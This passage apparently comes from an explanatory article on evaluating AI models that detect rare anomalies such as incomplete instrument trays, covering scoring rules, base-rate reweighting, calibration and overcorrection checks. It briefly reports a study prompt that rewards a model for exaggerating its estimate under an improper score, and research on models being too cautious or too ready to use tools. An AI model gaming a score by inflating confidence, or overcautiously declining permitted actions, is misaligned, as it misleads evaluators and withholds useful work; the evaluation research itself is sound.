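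| Reported probability | Accuracy | Brier | Logarithmic | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| 80% | 80% | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 99% | 80% | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.21 |

The last column is not a proper score, because a model would minimise the absolute difference by exaggerating its estimate to 100%. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) includes a prompt that tells a model it will be scored this way and then asks for its best estimate, so the instruction and the incentive conflict.

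The choice between the two proper scores matters when anomalies are rare. Suppose 1% of trays are incomplete and the pictures are useless. A model that always reports a 1% chance has an average Brier penalty of 0.0099, and one that always reports zero has almost the same penalty, 0.0100. Their average logarithmic penalties are 0.056 and infinity, respectively. A tester who uses the logarithmic score should therefore announce a minimum allowed probability, such as 1 in 100,000, so that one rounded zero doesn't decide the result.

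Proper scores need reweighting as well. On a test where half of the trays are incomplete, an unweighted Brier score favours a model whose prior probability of an incomplete tray is 50%. Weighting each item by how common its type is in actual use, or stating the test's true mix in the prompt, removes this incentive.

Adding costs directly to a probability score can also distort the answers. Pham and Tran deliberately used unequal rewards to train their system to express confidence in its notes. If a useful note has a 50% chance of being true, the system expresses 67% confidence in it. For a less useful note with the same chance, it expresses 20%. This may help another part of the system use the notes, but neither number is the probability that the note is true. A factory that wants to avoid misses should ask for undistorted probabilities and apply the costs when it decides which trays to recheck.

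### Plotting confidence against evidence quality

A graph can show whether the model relies more on its prior as the evidence gets worse, and whether it does so by the right amount. The horizontal axis is the quality of the evidence, measured by the model's own d′ at each level of blur. The vertical axis is the probability that the model gives to an anomaly. One line shows the altered items and another shows their ordinary twins. If 1% of cases are anomalies and the two curves have equal spread, an ideal judge would give these results:

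| d′ | Anomalies reported (equal costs) | Median probability of an anomaly, altered items | Median probability of an anomaly, ordinary twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | 97% | 0.0003% |
| 3 | 49% | 48% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 10% | 7% | 0.14% |
| 1 | 0.002% | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| 0 | 0% | 1% | 1% |

The lines should meet at the base rate when the picture is useless. A model whose lines meet at 50% has learned to expect anomalies. The model is overrating poor pictures if the line for altered items stays high as d′ falls, and giving its prior too much weight if that line stays low even when d′ is 4. The graph is easier to read in log-odds than in probabilities, because the two lines then move away from the prior by equal amounts, d′²/2 in each direction.

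The second column also shows why a falling score on blurred anomalies can be a good sign. When d′ drops from 3 to 2, the share of anomalies that the ideal judge reports falls from 49% to 10%.

Dong and colleagues plotted a related graph of the share of "yes" answers against the strength of the case for using a tool. For most models, the line was close to a single step. The models answered "yes" more often when the tool would help than when it would do harm, but none answered "yes" reliably more often when the benefit was large than when it was small. A test with only clear-cut cases would not have revealed this.

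### Setting the training mix

The simplest way to teach a model the right base rate is to train it on the deployment mix. But with 1% anomalies, 20,000 training pictures would include only 200 incomplete trays, which may be too few to learn from. A developer can instead include more anomalies and give each kind of item the same weight in training as in the reweighted score. Or the developer can correct the finished model's odds, as in the example of the dog photographs. If half of the training trays were incomplete but only 1% of those in deployment are, this correction subtracts ln(99), or about 4.6, from the log-odds of "incomplete".

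Godau and colleagues tested a version of this correction. Temperature scaling, a common calibration method, divides all of a model's scores by one number, so it can make the model less confident overall but cannot correct for a change in how common each class is. Godau and colleagues added a separate adjustment for each class and fitted it with weights for the new mix of classes. On average, this cut the expected cost of errors by 25% compared with no recalibration. The method needs an estimate of how common each class is where the model will be used, but no labelled images from there. It assumes that an incomplete tray looks the same in the factory as in the training set.

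Developers could also vary the base rate during training and state it in each prompt, so that the model learns to use whatever rate it is given. This is still a proposal, and they would need to test the model with rates that never appeared in training.

Training an AI on extra anomalies may change only its criterion for reporting them. People show a similar effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an experiment with seven remedies for missing rare targets. The only one that worked was inserting short periods with common targets and feedback, but it also increased false alarms.

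Dong and colleagues deliberately produced such a change in language models. They adjusted a model's internal states to make it say "yes" more often, then trained the original to imitate the adjusted copy. In four models, this moved the criterion without significantly changing sensitivity. On other benchmarks, accuracy rose if the model had been too cautious and fell if it had been too ready to act. Training on correct answers raised sensitivity but also moved the criterion. A developer should therefore report both sensitivity and criterion before and after training.

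Several held-out checks can detect overcorrection:

- A large set of ordinary items, to measure the false alarm rate. If the rate should stay below 0.12%, the developer needs about 2,500 complete trays without a single false alarm to show this with 95% confidence.
- Anomalies of a kind that the training did not include, such as a duplicate instrument or a different kit. A model that has only learned to answer "eleven" will fail on these.
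- Blank, heavily blurred and misleading pictures, and documents that contain common misconceptions.
- The same questions without any picture, to check that the model still knows what is usual.
- A comparison model fine-tuned on the same amount of ordinary data.

To avoid the problems of VQA-CP, every test should use the same trained copy of the model, and developers should choose its settings on a separate validation set.

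### Questions to ask about an evaluation

- Does it say what population the model will serve, and how common anomalies are there?
- Does every altered item have an ordinary twin, with separate scores for the two?
- Could a model do well by always trusting the evidence, or by always rejecting the usual answer?
- Does the evidence range from clear to useless, and is some of it misleading?
- Are hits and false alarms both available, so that a reader can calculate sensitivity and the criterion?
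- Do the headline scores reflect the deployment mix and the cost of each error?
- Does a proper scoring rule reward the model for honest doubt, and can it abstain?
- Are there enough ordinary cases to detect a false alarm rate that would matter in use?
- Has anyone checked the results on cases slipped into normal work?
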